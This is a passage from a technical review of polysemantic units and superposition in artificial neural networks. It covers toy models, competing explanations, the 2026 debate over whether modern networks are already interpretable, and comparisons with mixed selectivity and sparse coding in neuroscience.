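where f is the list of feature values and h is the list of unit activities. Each column of the table W is one feature's direction and gives that feature's effect on every unit. If d is larger than m, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. An attempt to read one feature then picks up some of the others, which is called interference. The features are in superposition if a decoder, a rule that works back from h to f, can still recover them well enough.

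In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one unit. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The first feature raises the unit's activity, h, and the second lowers it, so h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder uses a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The table shows the results for p = 0.05.

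| Features present | How often | h | ReLU decoder's answer | Best linear estimate of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25 percent | 0 | Neither (correct) | 0.05 |
| Feature 1 | 4.75 percent | 1 | Feature 1 (correct) | 0.55 |
| Feature 2 | 4.75 percent | −1 | Feature 2 (correct) | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.25 percent | 0 | Neither (wrong) | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 percent here, and this share approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer.

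A linear decoder can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. It cannot treat −1 like 0, so the second feature always distorts its estimate of the first. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so the best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

The unit could instead represent only the first feature and ignore the second. The average squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² for the shared unit. With p = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005, so sharing the unit reduces the error to a tenth. The shared unit is polysemantic because its activity changes in response to two unrelated features.

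### What the toy models learned

This calculation shows that sharing can help, but not that training leads to it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. In one example, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four features as two opposite pairs, like f₁ and f₂ above. At 90 percent, it represented all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

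Larger layers allow far more sharing, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units. In a layer with 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. One active feature then hardly affects the readings of the others, and a ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove the error. But if 100 features are active at once, the errors typically add up to about 0.3, so the explanation depends on features being rarely present.

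In the same year, Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a network should divide its dimensions among features. As Shi and colleagues explain, they define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, |wᵢ| is its length and wᵢ · wⱼ measures its overlap with the direction of feature j. The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

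In Scherlis and colleagues' model, the best division of dimensions among features gives the most important features a whole dimension each and drops the least important. Features in between can share dimensions only if their values have a kurtosis above 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is either on or off exceeds the threshold if it is on less than about 21 percent of the time. The exact threshold depends on the model, but it makes the claim that features must be sparse more precise.

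These networks only store features and read them back, whereas the units in a trained network also compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network can compute absolute values in superposition, but later experiments suggest that training does not always lead networks to compute this way. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which a network with 50 hidden units must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. In an early version, the network seemed to compute more functions than it had units. A later analysis found that the target also contained an unintended mixture of the inputs, and the network's advantage disappeared without it.

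In 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixture. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, the network used 5 to 7 units for each input and each unit for 10 to 12 inputs. Both networks had the same shortage of units and the same sparse inputs, so these two conditions do not guarantee polysemantic units.

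Applying the explanation to a real network also requires knowing what its features are. Elhage and colleagues consider "cat" and "car" to be features and "cat or car" to be a mixture, but they found this distinction hard to define. They prefer to define a feature as a property that would reliably have its own unit in a sufficiently large network. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it predicts that a small network's cat-and-car unit should be replaced by separate units for cats and cars in a large enough network.

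### What was new since 1986

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's spelling network already had three main parts of this explanation: words with unrelated meanings shared units, sememes were rare enough for the sharing to work, and the researchers accepted a small error rate in order to use fewer units. The readout was also nonlinear, since a sememe came on only if all the active word-set units signalled it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that superposition is not a new idea, and they list distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning among related ideas.

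The 1986 chapter did not show how sparseness and importance determine whether training leads to sharing. Its formula took the word sets as given and treated all sememes alike. In the toy models, the same kind of network switched from dropping features to sharing dimensions as the features became sparser. The chapter also did not describe features geometrically, as overlapping directions. In its formula, a word either activates a unit or doesn't, so two words cannot share a unit by pushing its activity in opposite directions. Hinton and his colleagues used the formula to show that shared units can work, not to explain puzzling units in networks that had learned some other task.

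### Sharing by accident

Hinton's simulated spelling network shared its units even though it had enough to give each word its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) and an earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues identified one way for units to become polysemantic without a shortage. Before training, a network's connections are random, so two features may happen to have their strongest connection to the same unit. Training can then strengthen both connections, even if other units are free. According to Shi and colleagues, noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep both features on the same unit.

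The expected number of such collisions is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n features settles on one of m units at random. Any two features have a 1 in m chance of choosing the same unit, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that share a unit is

n(n − 1)/(2m), or roughly n²/(2m).

With 100 features and 1,000 units, the expected number of feature pairs that share a unit is about five, even though there are ten units for every feature. The expected number falls below one only with about 5,000 units. The same arithmetic makes a shared birthday likely in a fairly small group of people.

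Some collisions, in which two features share a unit, disappear during training. If both features raise the unit's activity, a decoder cannot distinguish them, so training moves them onto different units to reduce the error. If one raises the activity and the other lowers it, as in h = f₁ − f₂, a ReLU decoder can distinguish them, and training leaves them on the same unit. The two signs are equally likely to match or differ, so about half the collisions should survive, or n²/(4m) for n features and m units.

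The argument works best if the two features never occur together, as in the original toy setup. When both are present, they cancel out and the decoder misses them. If that happened often, training would probably separate them. Accidental sharing should therefore be most common between features that rarely occur in the same input, such as hedge mazes and terriers. Superposition is also more likely for such pairs, so an experimenter cannot tell the two explanations apart by looking at which features share a unit.

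### Features at an angle to the units

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for units to be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is rotation, where the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the units. For example, one unit carries the sum of "green" and "square", and another carries their difference.

In some parts of a network, nothing makes features line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues use the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. If we rotate all the embeddings and apply the opposite rotation to the connections that take them as input, the network computes the same thing. The individual numbers in an embedding therefore have no special status, and we have no reason to expect them to be monosemantic.

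A ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. The table shows the two rotated units before and after a ReLU.

| Object | Sum unit, difference unit | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither green nor square | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Green | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Square | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0 |
| Green and square | 1.41, 0 | 1.41, 0 |

After the ReLU, a green square produces the same activity as a square of another colour at twice the strength. If the features are graded, later units can no longer distinguish the two. If "green" and "square" each had their own unit, the ReLU would not affect them. Training therefore somewhat favours aligning features with units wherever a function like the ReLU acts on the units, which is why Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for units of this kind.

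*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity mainly to rotation. Nonlinear functions partly counteract this, according to the paper, but not enough to remove every polysemantic unit. Rotation is a convincing explanation for embeddings, but less so for hidden units that follow a ReLU, because a ReLU can discard information from a rotated code.

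### A common property that nobody noticed

A unit may seem polysemantic because the experimenter doesn't know what the things that excite it have in common. In a comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, one reader imagines someone who has never heard of entropy studying a unit that tracks it. The unit responds in various situations, including when two gases mix, and the observer concludes that it is polysemantic.

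In language models, the inputs that activate a seemingly polysemantic unit may have a word in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier work on polysemantic units had not checked for shared word forms. A unit that responds to river banks and savings banks looks polysemantic if the experimenter sorts its inputs by meaning, but the word "bank" explains both responses. Hinton's word-set units for words starting with HE were ambiguous in the same way, because those words can differ in meaning but share their first letters.

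The property may also lie in what the unit does rather than what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that was active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit made the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automated description of when the unit is active did not mention John.

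Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. This resembles the labelled-line argument in neuroscience, in which a cell's meaning depends on where its signal goes. It also shows that whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends heavily on the definition. The John unit has a single effect, but it responds to both a password cracker and an evangelist, which share only a name.

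The four explanations make different predictions about a network whose units an experimenter can add, retrain or analyse:

| Explanation | With more units | With a different random start | Directions of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Sharing becomes unnecessary once there are enough units | Different features may share a unit | Overlapping, and more numerous than the units |
| Accident | Sharing declines gradually, in proportion to 1/m | Different features share a unit | No more numerous than the units |
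| Rotation | Little change | The angle may change | At right angles to one another but not aligned with the units |
| Unnoticed common property | The unit may divide into units with narrower, related meanings | The same combination tends to come back | One direction for everything the unit responds to |

### The challenge from Goodfire

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes Cammarata as a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, a start-up that had discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the result. But Cammarata is also criticising his own work, since he was one of Olah's co-authors in 2020. He calls the essay informal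 and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Part of his argument concerns the circuit that the 2020 article used to introduce superposition. In InceptionV1, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of units for dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network stored the car feature across those units so that later units could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination. He adds that the article showed only this circuit, and that he knows of no second published example with the right structure.

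Cammarata also retrained the network with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. With the new design, 99 to 100 percent were, even though the network's size and training photographs stayed the same. If a shortage of units had caused the problem, the redesign should not have solved it. However, a network's design can also affect how much its later layers have to represent, and he writes that the old design made them "overflow".

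His comparison of networks of different sizes tests superposition more directly. He trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. In a small network, one unit responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for specific cars. Based on the toy models, one would expect units in small networks to combine cars with unrelated things instead.

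Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. He watched one unit during training and saw that it first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is closely related to the one before, but an experimenter who saw only the first and last would find no common property. Such a unit is still polysemantic by the usual definition, but Cammarata claims that its meanings are not arbitrary, because each one grew out of another. His view is close to Hinton's advice in 1986 that a network should use the same unit for related things.

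For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 percent of units counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, so the two figures don't show how much the units themselves have changed. He warns that his estimate depends on what counts as one thing and how many weak responses one includes. For instance, a unit for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

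Counting poles instead of units also affects the estimate. A pole is one direction of a unit's activity, positive or negative. In the smallest example of superposition, h = f₁ − f₂, the positive pole represents f₁ and the negative pole represents f₂. A count of poles would classify each as representing a single feature, even though the unit represents two unrelated ones.

### Testing the challenge

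Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire reported more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that divides many of its units into groups called experts. A component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of these experts. For each token, they switched off the 92.2 percent of expert units with the weakest activity. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mostly on the units that respond most strongly.

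They then traced which earlier units caused each unit to fire and which later units used its output, and sorted its responses into "modes" based on these connections. Most units had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also had AI agents describe units. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A simulation based on the descriptions undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing a unit.

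These results show that a short text can describe what most units do, but a short text can also list two unrelated things. Tigges and colleagues state that some units are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples is a unit that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The state's weather or the shared ending "-ado" might link the two, or they might be unrelated.

Independent work supports parts of their case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared individual units with the directions found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns many directions and describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because they thought individual units were too polysemantic to study. Arora and colleagues found that units provide an equally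 sparse description.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split some of the network's polysemantic units into more monosemantic features, and found curve detectors that had no individual units of their own. This is evidence that single units do not show everything the network represents. The result fits superposition but does not establish it, because two broadly tuned units could represent a curve at an angle between their preferred ones, much as in coarse coding. Sparse autoencoders can also score well for the wrong reasons. Shi and colleagues report that versions whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

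In a 2021 study that the survey cites, the inputs that most excited a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most excited a real unit. By itself, a plausible description of a unit's strongest responses is therefore weak evidence that the unit has one role.

The most detailed reply to Goodfire so far concerns sparseness. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) noted that Goodfire's sparseness figures came from one model and repeated the test on 23. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many units it needed per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Goodfire's own model, counting a shared expert that is always on raised the share from 7.8 percent to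 about 18 percent.

inneratom-ai also found that some of the apparent selectivity may come from the router. If it sends an expert mostly tokens of one kind, the expert's units will seem selective because they never receive anything else. When the experimenters sorted the tokens in two other models with a standard clustering program instead, the units looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router depends less on the identity of the token.

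These results weaken Goodfire's evidence for sparseness more than its claim about meaning. A larger model may use more units per token because it represents more properties of the text, even if every unit is monosemantic. A model could also use few units per token while each unit served many unrelated purposes, as in Willshaw's memory. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of how many purposes each unit serves.

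testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate how models behave in situations beyond their training data. A description based on ordinary text may not be enough for this, because a unit that looks clean on ordinary text could also respond to something that hardly ever occurs there. The experimenter's choice of texts limits the conclusion in the same way as the choice of pictures does in a recording session.

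### How much does each cause contribute?

Shi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had measured the relative contributions of these causes in a trained model. Toy models show that superposition and accident can each produce polysemantic units, and simple algebra shows that rotation can too. Experimenters choose the features in a toy model and can check every direction, but in a trained network they have to estimate the features first, using a method that may be based on one of the explanations.

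Later work changes the estimate of how many units need explaining. If Cammarata's audit is right, most poles in a modern language model have one main function, and most of the rest have related functions. The audit does not sort the remaining units by cause, and it cannot detect a unit whose two poles have unrelated meanings. For InceptionV1, his redesigned network suggests that much of the original polysemanticity came from the design, but it doesn't show how the old design made each unit polysemantic.

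An experimenter could test the cause of this sharing directly by training the same network from many random starts and recording which things share a unit each time. If cats and cars kept sharing one, they would probably have an unnoticed property in common. If the pairings changed between runs, the experimenter could add units and see how quickly the sharing declined. Sharing caused by superposition should largely disappear once there are enough units for the features, whereas accidental sharing should only halve each time the number of units doubles.

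## Is polysemanticity in networks the same as what neuroscientists found?

One unit in InceptionV1 seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps also to boats. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, give it as an example of polysemanticity and add in a footnote that neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods for studying brains and artificial networks, more cautiously call the two notions similar. Shi and colleagues treat them as different.

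The disagreement matters because some researchers infer superposition from mixed selectivity. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that neural systems use superposition, partly because of growing evidence of mixed selectivity in brains and networks. If mixed selectivity has other causes, finding it in a brain is weak evidence for superposition.

### Spreading out and squeezing in

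The InceptionV1 unit would have mixed selectivity if we counted "there is a dog's nose" and "there is a metal pole" as two independent variables. But many neurons with mixed selectivity are not polysemantic. A prefrontal neuron that responds to one object only during a recall test combines two variables, the object and the task, but a short phrase can fully describe what it responds to.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proposed benefits also differ. Mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many dimensions, as in Rigotti's recordings, whereas superposition fits many features into a few dimensions, as in the toy models.

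Superposition is useful only if later neurons can recover each feature, and mixing can make that harder. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma, in which each neuron's response to two stimuli was a weighted average of its responses to each. This mixing reduced the accuracy of recovering the separate stimuli more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling the variability of their spike counts did. The result does not apply directly to superposition, because both stimuli were always present and the analysis did not allow a decoder with a threshold. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need some combination of the stimuli, such as the mouse's rule for matching fruit.

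The table compares four kinds of neuron or unit that respond to more than one thing.

| | What it combines | Proposed cause | Proposed benefit | What an experimenter can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic unit | Things with no evident common property, such as dog noses and metal poles | Too few units, accident, rotation or an unnoticed common property | Room for more features, if the cause is superposition | Its exact activity for millions of inputs, and all its connections |
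| Neuron with mixed selectivity | Variables such as an object and a rule | Varied connections and a threshold, perhaps adjusted by learning | Later neurons can pick out more combinations | Its spikes in the conditions of one or two tasks |
| Concept cell | Pictures and names of one person or place, and sometimes of related ones | Learned associations, and perhaps chance sharing | Recognition in any form, and recall of linked memories | Its spikes for about 90 pictures |
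| Coarse-coded unit | Neighbouring values on one or more scales | Broad, overlapping tuning | Precision with fewer units | A smooth response curve, if the experimenter varies the right property |

Only the polysemantic unit responds to unrelated things by definition. Neurons of any other kind might also do so, but an experimenter would have to show this separately.

### Did neuroscientists lack the tools?

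Neuroscientists had recorded neurons with mixed selectivity long before the 2000s, although Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neuroscience had developed the tools to identify and study it "only in the last decade or two". Identifying such a neuron takes one electrode and a second stimulus. Pfaffmann published recordings of taste fibres that responded to several kinds of substance in 1941, and Erickson built a theory on such fibres in the 1960s. In 1987 Sejnowski described a cortical neuron whose response to a moving bar depended on how the background moved.

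Experimenters had often tested only one stimulus or task, and before Cromer's experiment they rarely trained a monkey on more than one problem. They already had the tools to test more but chose to run narrower experiments.

The claim is more accurate for research on what mixing does, which uses recent methods such as imaging thousands of neurons at once, silencing a brain area with light and running a million pictures through a digital twin. But the theory is older. Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1962 had a layer of randomly mixed units, and Black and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Hinton for the possibility of one unit responding to several features.

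### Composition and superposition

Some comparisons use the broader term "distributed representation". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls superposition a subtype of it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likens the behaviour of artificial networks to distributed representation in the brain, and mentions that the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow. This is weak evidence for superposition, since the patient could have linked the two actresses by watching *Friends*.

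Olah's distinction between composition and superposition shows why calling a code "distributed" is not enough to establish that its units are polysemantic. The semi-local code for coloured shapes is distributed, but each of its units is monosemantic.

Olah also argues that the two strategies compete. A network of *m* on-off units has 2^m patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If exactly one feature is present at a time, the same units can represent 2^m features. Twenty units can represent 20 features that combine freely, or about a million that never occur together.

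Real features lie between these extremes. If at most two of the *n* features are present at once, there are 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 possible combinations, and 20 units have enough patterns for 1,447 features. This is only a limit from counting, and later units would need a nonlinear rule to read such a code. But it shows that when some combinations never occur, the patterns they would have needed can be used to represent more features.

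People often claim that distributed representations offer both composition and superposition. Composition lets a network apply what it has learned about green things to a new green shape, while superposition lets it represent more things than it has units. A network can use some of each, but the more it uses one, the less it can use the other.

Olah thought someone in neuroscience or connectionism might well have noticed this before, and asked readers for references. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition of superposition, in which the pattern for "A and B" is the sum of the patterns for A and for B. In their example, an image-recognition network's activity for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was roughly the sum of its activity for each.

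The semi-local code also satisfies Smolensky's definition of superposition, because the pattern for a green square is the sum of the patterns for "green" and "square". His definition therefore includes what Olah calls composition, so it does not quite match the distinction Olah was asking about.

The 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart comes closer. In its ape example, sharing units helps the network generalise, whereas its word-set units save space but do not help with new words. The chapter therefore contains both strategies and some of the tension between them, though it does not name them separately or quantify the drawbacks of each.

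### Concept cells in CLIP

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that respond to high-level concepts in photographs, hand drawings and written text, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recount in *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024). Their 2024 paper compares one of these units to the human cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and name.

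The cell and the unit resemble each other mainly in invariance, since both respond to text as well as pictures. This is weaker evidence that they are similarly selective, because a unit could respond to an actress in every form and also to something unrelated. Black and colleagues cite the same 2021 paper as evidence of polysemantic units in networks that handle both pictures and text. CLIP's training explains the invariance fairly directly, since it rewarded the network for treating a picture and its caption as equivalent. A patient may learn in quite a different way that a face and a name belong together.

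### Looking for directions in the brain

If features lie along directions that do not match single neurons, an experimenter may find them by combining the activity of several neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) applied the same procedure to a network and to brains. A clustering program grouped images that evoked similar patterns of activity, and each group defined a direction. The researchers then took the five images that most strongly activated each neuron or direction and used an image-recognition network to measure how similar they were. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars should get a low similarity score.

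They also simulated a test that people had taken earlier. Given nine images that strongly excite a neuron, the program had to choose which of two other images also excites it. The program's choices matched people's reasonably well for early layers and less well for later ones.

In ResNet50, the directions scored higher than the single units. Directions also scored higher in two data sets from monkeys, one with 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, and the other with 159 neurons from a face patch and 2,100 pictures of faces. In the first monkey data set, some directions corresponded to faces, keyboard keys or round objects. Directions also did better than single measurements in human brain scans, and they matched more closely across people and sessions.

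Klindt and colleagues conclude that the brain might use superposition, but their results would also fit composition. Suppose one neuron responds to green things and another to squares. The five best images for the first could be a green square, a green circle and three other green shapes. The best images for the sum of the two neurons would all be green squares, which look more alike. The direction given by this sum would therefore get a higher score than either neuron, although both neurons are monosemantic and there is no superposition.

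When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks, directions were again more interpretable than units, so the advantage comes partly from the images or the method. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to show that a population carries more readable features than it has neurons, which the interpretability scores do not measure.

Colin and colleagues found a similar advantage with human judges. They collected 15,720 responses from 560 people, each of whom judged either units in ResNet50 or directions extracted from the images that excited those units most. The directions were easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, and the network relied on them more. But the method searched for a simpler pattern within each unit's top images, so it could also have made a broad but monosemantic unit look narrower.

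### How sparse coding moved between the fields

The main method for finding such directions comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex describes each image as a sum of a few patterns from a larger set, called a dictionary. For an image *x*, the program looks for a dictionary *D* and a list of strengths *a* that make

|x − Da|² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term measures the error in the reconstructed image, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. The number λ sets the balance. When the program learned from photographs of natural scenes, it found patches of edges at different angles, much like the stimuli that excite Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells.

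Researchers later applied sparse coding to representations inside language programs. Shi and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Arora and others of words with several meanings. In Arora's model of text, the list of numbers for a word such as "bank" is roughly a weighted sum of the lists for its separate meanings, and sparse coding can recover those separate lists. *From superposition to sparse codes*, by Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, also cites a 2012 study in which people's precision on a test of interpretability was 92 percent with a sparse code for words, compared with 46 percent with a standard dense code.

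A sparse autoencoder does nearly the same thing, but it learns an encoder that estimates the strengths in one step instead of searching for the best ones for every input. One common version keeps only the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

The mathematics is similar, but the neurons have a different role in it. For Olshausen and Field, the image was the data and the strengths *a* stood for the activity of neurons, so the theory explained why each neuron is selective. In a sparse autoencoder, the activity of the network's units is the data *x*. Interpretability researchers use this method because the units do not seem selective enough, and they hope that the strengths will be. A good reconstruction is therefore not sufficient, because the dictionary also has to match features that the network itself uses.

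He and colleagues note that neuroscientists' standard methods for analysing populations of neurons assume that fewer factors than neurons drive the activity, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to look for more. Because the standard methods cannot recover more factors than there are neurons, finding only a few factors in a recording is not evidence against superposition.

Researchers have begun to bring the method back to neuroscience. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) inserted a sparse autoencoder into POYO+, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. Neural recordings have no equivalent of a fixed vocabulary, so it is hard to find patterns that mean the same thing across animals and sessions. A transformer trained on many mice represents their recordings in a common form, which researchers can search for such patterns.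 But the features found this way are features of the transformer, and an experimenter would still have to connect each one to the mouse's neurons.

### Do brains and networks share their axes?

If features were assigned to neurons arbitrarily, single neurons in one brain should have no special match in another. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, using several kinds of brain data and networks trained on natural images or sounds. The preferred axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks. They also found that these axes keep fewer neurons active and reduce the wiring needed to connect to later neurons.

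This counts against arbitrary rotation as a general explanation for neurons that are hard to interpret. It may also help explain where the axes come from. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that artificial networks develop units similar to face-selective and food-selective cells without any information that faces and food matter to people, although that importance might seem to explain such cells. It proposes that the nonlinear functions applied to each unit favour some axes over others.

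Neurons can have similar tuning in different brains without being monosemantic. Two brains could each use one neuron for both dog noses and metal poles, for instance if these objects rarely occur together anywhere. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* instead interprets the strong resemblance of tuning across individuals and species, from cells in primary visual cortex to face cells, as a sign that some prominent features have their own neurons.

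Superposition could also hide a similarity between representations. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show how with a calculation. Suppose a unit in one network responds only to wheels, while its best match in another responds equally to wheels, faces and clocks. If the three features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the units is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks represent all three features perfectly. If both networks put two features on every unit but pair them differently, the highest correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is 0.5.

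Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting connections. Each network had 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair combined their shared features differently, and nearly all units had a best match below 0.5. Comparing features from sparse autoencoders instead of units raised the similarity sharply in networks with 16 or 32 units. With 8 units, it fell, perhaps because the two networks represented different features.

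They also tested whether the features help predict human brain activity, using scans from four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. They first predicted the response at each point in the higher visual cortex from a weighted sum of unit activities in ResNet50 or a vision transformer. In one person, replacing the units with features from a sparse autoencoder improved the predictions by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for the transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns.

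The autoencoders had learned only from the networks, so the improvement suggests that the brain's responses depend on some of the same features. It does not show that the brain stores them in superposition, because a weighted sum can predict a neuron that combines three unrelated features as well as it can predict one that responds to a single feature. Longon and colleagues say that it is uncertain whether brains use superposition, and that the autoencoders may have built useful new features instead of separating existing ones.

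V4 neurons with one exciting and one suppressing feature offer a more direct comparison. Karantzas and colleagues liken them to "concept axes" in DINO, an image network that learns without labels, whose opposite ends have opposite meanings. But each DINO axis is defined across a whole population of units, whereas each V4 neuron seems to have its own axis. These neurons also resemble the smallest example of superposition, *h* = f₁ − f₂, where two features push one unit in opposite directions. If the neurons do use superposition, the two features should rarely occur in the same scene, and later neurons should use firing below the resting rate as a signal. An experimenter could test the first prediction by counting how often the features occur together in natural photographs.

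### Why the same test is harder in a brain

A weak response to an unrelated object is harder to detect in a neuron than in a trained network, because a neuron's response varies each time the same picture is shown. Suppose a neuron fires two spikes on average when nothing excites it and three in response to an unrelated object. If its spike counts vary as much as counts of independent random events, six presentations (the number in the Jennifer Aniston study) leave an uncertainty of about 0.7 spikes in the average, so the extra spike is easy to miss. It would take 27 presentations to make the difference three times as large as the uncertainty. One presentation is enough in a network, because its response to a given picture is always exactly the same.

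Noise may also limit superposition. In a brain, random spikes can push weak interference above a decoder's threshold, so features may have to overlap less or be spread across more neurons.

Recording only some of the neurons can also make a population look as if it uses superposition when it does not. The two units that carry the sum and the difference of "green" and "square" involve no superposition, but if an electrode picks up only the sum, the experimenter has one neuron for two features and cannot separate them. The same happens when someone records 200 neurons out of millions. Brain scans do not solve this, since each measurement combines the activity of many neurons.

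The experimenter also has to choose which pictures to show. A feature that occurs in one photograph in a thousand has a 9 percent chance of appearing among 90 random pictures, and would appear about ten times among 10,000. Sparse autoencoders need far more examples than that, which is why Longon and colleagues trained theirs on networks rather than on the brain scans. Rare features can share neurons with little interference, but a recording session is also most likely to miss them.
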